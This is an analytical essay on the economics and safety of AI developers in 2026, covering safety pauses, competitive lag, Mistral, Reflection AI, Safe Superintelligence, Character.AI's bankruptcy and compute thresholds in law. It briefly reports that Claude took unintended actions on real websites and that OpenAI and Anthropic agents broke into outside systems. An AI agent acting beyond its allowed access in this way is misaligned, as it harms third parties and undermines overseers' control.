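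Permanent precautions may delay a developer more than a short pause does. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. If these measures slowed its research by 3%, it would lose another 11 days every year. But the measures could also save time by preventing a more serious incident and a longer pause.

In October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This should delay research less than a training pause would, because training can continue. Anthropic must test web agents on copies of websites instead, which may make it harder to predict how they will behave on real sites.

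Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. A developer that withheld a model for six months would look about seven points behind on public indices, but its research wouldn't be delayed because its staff could still use the model. Anthropic has warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

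The financial effect would come later. A developer that sells only its second-best model is likely to grow more slowly, and Anthropic would have very little money left for extra compute if its revenue growth halved. A developer that withholds its best model could therefore fall behind the frontier because of lost sales, even if that model was the best in the world.

What matters for a developer's position is how long it stops compared with its rivals:

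added lag = length of its own pause − length of its rivals' pause

If all the leading developers paused for three months, none would lose its place to another, but one that paused alone would use up half of the six months that separate the leader from a developer that is no longer frontier-competitive. This explains much of the reluctance to act alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does.

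On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy and replaced it with goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Investors paid more for Anthropic's shares despite the low score and the weaker commitment.

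### Why some developers absorb scandals

Anthropic was short of chips for most of 2026, so it could lose some customers at little cost. When one customer left, the same chips could serve others who were running into usage limits. A developer with spare capacity can't offset its losses this way, and it still has to pay for the unused chips. Anthropic's larger compute commitments in later years will make it more vulnerable to losing customers.

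OpenAI and Anthropic were fortunate that their agent incidents became public at the same time, because a customer worried about one company couldn't switch to the other for a cleaner record. If only one company's agents had broken into outside systems, that company might have lost more business.

SpaceXAI depended less on public approval because it could promote Grok to X's users and Musk's rocket company could pay for its chips. The scandals may have driven away business customers, though this is hard to measure. Excluding the new cloud contracts, its AI business earned less than a tenth as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, but companies also had technical reasons to prefer Claude.

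Anthropic says its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force a change of direction after a scandal, but this control also ties the company closely to the founders' reputations.

A start-up that depends on its next funding round has much less protection. Suppose a scandal delays that round by six months, and the start-up can't add chips in the meantime. If its compute would otherwise have quadrupled in a year, it ends the six months with half the compute it had planned. By the lag formula, it is then about 3.3 months behind.

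## What a developer still contributes after losing capacity or staff

A developer that falls behind can still matter to the field, in four ways:

- advancing capability, by building models that do something no earlier model could, or by inventing methods that the leaders adopt
- publishing research and open-weight models that other people can study and build on
- supplying others with compute, or with products they use
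- influencing safety, by changing how other developers test and restrict their models or how governments regulate them

A developer that falls behind or stops building its own models can still have compute to supply or a large user base. SpaceXAI is behind in capability, but SpaceX supplies compute to Anthropic and Google. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped building its own models after Google hired its founders in 2024. It still had over 20 million monthly users in January 2026, according to a lawsuit by the Kentucky Attorney General (2026).

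### Mistral and Reflection AI

Mistral, a French developer, trained its Large 4 model on very little hardware. The training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in Mistral's own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If those were GB200s, they equal about 10,000 H100s, or 0.6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even at the high price that Google pays SpaceX, the run would have cost only:

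4,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours × $11.50 ≈ $66 million

Experiments probably cost several times more than the final run. If that run took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, the whole programme would have cost about $700 million at that price. Mistral also has a science team of roughly 300 people.

Reflection AI has more chips than Mistral but a weaker model. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates that Reflection's two main contracts provide 80 to 120 MW, including cooling. At about 3.1 kilowatts per GB300 chip, that is enough for 26,000 to 39,000 chips, six to ten times as many as Mistral used. Reflection pays SpaceX alone $1.8 billion a year in rent. But those payments began only in July 2026, and Reflection previewed its first model, Beam, on 5 October, so Beam may have used only a small part of this capacity.

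Both companies released their models' weights, or parameters, in October. Mistral published these comparisons:

| Test | Large 4 | Best rival open-weight model in the comparison | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, on whether a project would accept the model's code | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, on command-line tasks | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, on finding and fixing security flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | 34% |

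Mistral says that Large 4 leads open-weight models in coding and defensive security. Large 4's lead in coding is tiny, and two Chinese models beat it in security. Graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78% of blind comparisons. Mistral is therefore among the best open-weight developers again, but is not at the frontier.

Reflection tries to compete on cost instead. A customer's cost for a task is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token, and Reflection trained Beam to use fewer tokens, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Mistral similarly says that Large 4 matches GLM-5.3 on a coding index with 47% fewer tokens per task. Reflection also published its training recipes with the weights, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training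 recipes*. The recipes may be its most useful contribution, since other developers can use them without using Beam.

Both companies have potential customers who care about more than benchmark scores. Reflection wants to sell to Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). Mistral offers Large 4 to banks, manufacturers and governments that want to run a model on their own hardware. In tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, Large 4 found about as many security flaws in code as other frontier models. Few suppliers outside China offer a model that customers can control, so Mistral can win customers who need one while remaining months behind Anthropic. Reflection will find it harder to win these customers while Large 4 is so much better than Beam.

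Mistral also does some safety work. It gave developers, security experts and government authorities about three weeks to test Large 4 before publishing the weights, and in August it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that detects unsafe content.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company had raised $7 billion before Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest a reported $5 billion more, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer. The company has no revenue, keeps its research secret and has almost no public output.

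SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). It hasn't published how much compute it has, so even ten times as much could be small compared with OpenAI's. Globes reported in late August that SSI might be close to announcing a product (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

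Nvidia may be the first outsider to benefit from SSI's ideas, because the two companies plan to use them in developing Nvidia's chips. SSI has had little visible influence on safety practice, because other developers can't adopt methods it doesn't publish. Its secrecy also makes its capability hard to judge, and investors are relying largely on Sutskever's record.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). By February 2025 it had 20 million monthly users, but few of them paid. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month. At the monthly price of $9.99 given in PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of users.

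Character.AI's monthly compute bill was $13.8 million in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million from January to August 2026. It reduced the bill partly by adapting other developers' open-weight models instead of building new ones. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's account of the court documents. Anthropic also spent more on compute than it earned in early 2025, but investors covered its losses until its revenue caught up.

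Character.AI's scandals affected its finances, unlike most scandals at larger developers. Families sued, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. In October 2025 the company barred under-18s from talking to the chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Many employees quit because they doubted the company would survive. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Koebler, the company partly blamed legal costs in its court filings, but also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

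In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won an auction for Character.AI's app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together, the bids total slightly less than Character.AI spent on compute in the first eight months of the year. A court still has to approve the sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

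Character.AI stopped advancing capability in 2024, and two years later it couldn't afford to run its product. A popular product can outlast a developer's own research, but only if users pay more than it costs to serve them. Character.AI has influenced safety mainly by giving regulators an example of harm to respond to.

### Whether a developer can come back

Google and Meta have both recovered after falling about a generation behind. Google's chatbot was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, but by October 2026 its Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta got close to the leaders about 15 months after it began rebuilding its laboratory, though it may not stay there. Both companies had huge advertising revenue and large numbers of their own chips. No start-up has clearly made the same recovery, and Mistral has come back only among open-weight developers.

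Rising costs make a start-up less likely to return to the frontier. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* estimated the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024, $7–11 billion in 2025 and $35–45 billion in 2026. The 2026 estimate is for a site of about 1 GW and is consistent with Epoch AI's later figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. SSI would have $12 billion if it received all of Nvidia's reported investment and had spent nothing. That would cover a frontier system at 2025 costs, but less than a third of one at 2026 costs.

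Renting lowers the initial cost. Cleanview expects AI data centres to earn $10–12 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, renting a gigawatt would cost $10–12 billion a year, which SSI could afford for about one year. It would then need either large revenue or another funding round of the same size.

A better method might not be enough to overcome this. According to a reply in the comments below the *Musings* essay, SSI was rumoured to be working on models that keep learning while they work. Even if SSI succeeded first, according to the same reply, rivals might copy or rediscover the method, as they did with OpenAI's reasoning models, and would already have the chips to use it. Building a frontier system takes at least a year, so if the method stays secret for a year, the newcomer's lead is over by the time its data centre opens. A newcomer can avoid much of this delay by renting chips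 that are already running, so suppliers such as SpaceX are important to anyone hoping to enter.

Most newcomers depend on a chipmaker or a cloud company. Nvidia has invested in Reflection and SSI, and in March 2026 it agreed to deploy at least 1 GW of chips with Thinking Machines Lab. Google has invested in Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three colleagues started in August, and supplies its cloud computing. FutureSearch's median forecast gives Thinking Machines 0.7 GW at the end of 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic should each have about seven times as much at the end of 2026. New companies can still produce useful methods, good small models or products, but by these estimates few will compete at the frontier unless they are part of a much larger company.

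### What a smaller frontier means for safety

Some researchers have argued that a race with fewer developers is safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking helps a team more than skill does. In this model, a careless team that is too far behind to win does no harm.

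Agreements are also simpler with fewer developers. Five companies form ten pairs that might distrust each other, while three companies form only three. Oversight may be easier too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through compute because they can detect and count large numbers of chips, and very few companies make them. The paper also warns that badly designed compute rules could centralise power.

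How much the leaders gain from an agreement to pause depends on how close the followers are. In the summer of 2026, the best Chinese developers were four to seven months behind. If the American leaders paused without them, a Chinese developer could reach the frontier in about that time, or somewhat later if it had relied on learning from the leaders' new models. A long pause therefore needs the followers' agreement too, and counting only the developers at the frontier understates how hard it is to arrange.

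Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues against concentration because researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about frontier models. Marciniak cites Ahmed and Wahed (2020), who describe a "de-democratisation" of AI research, and Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found that unequal access to compute threatens independent scrutiny. Having several products on the market doesn't solve this if they all depend on the same chips and cloud companies, as many of the newcomers do.

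Marciniak sees the greatest risk to people's rights when a service matters to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. Size isn't harmful in itself, in Marciniak's view. With only two or three frontier developers, each would be harder to replace. If they also kept their best models internal, outsiders would know less about what those models can do. The article reviews evidence about large technology companies and human rights in the European Union, so it doesn't weigh these harms against the danger of a race.

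A trailing developer can still cause harm. The race model is about a single disaster caused by the most powerful system, but Character.AI's alleged harms to children didn't require a frontier model. A company that is losing money may also have less to spend on safety, although Character.AI introduced its ban on under-18s while it was in financial trouble.

A trailing developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people download. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to refuse less. Open weights also give outside researchers a capable model to examine, which partly addresses the worry about scrutiny. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on how dangerous the model is at release, and open-weight models are only months behind the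 frontier.

A developer's chips also stay in use after it falls behind. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, its own research shrank, but the compute went to a developer closer to the frontier. Having fewer competitors therefore doesn't necessarily reduce total compute or slow progress. If a developer fails completely, its models and users' data may go to the highest bidder. In Character.AI's case, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the sale, but the standard contract for bidders included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the accounts and data of under-18s won't transfer to the buyer.

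### How compute thresholds treat a developer that drops back

Some AI laws regulate developers based on how much compute they use for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires only developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework.

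These are fixed numbers, so a developer that falls behind its rivals keeps its duties as long as it trains large enough models. Large 4 probably falls between the two thresholds. A GB200 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. If the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed:

4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million × 30% ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

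Mistral would therefore have to meet the EU's stricter requirements for Large 4, while the model would be well below California's threshold.

Training compute is a poor measure of the risk from efficient followers' models. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it, although DeepSeek-V3 is at least as capable by the earlier MMLU-Pro comparison. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after noticing it.

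Even if SSI trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, its lack of revenue would exempt it from California's requirement to publish a safety framework. A developer that stops training and rents out its chips has even fewer obligations, since neither law imposes duties on a company for supplying the compute that another developer uses to train a frontier model.
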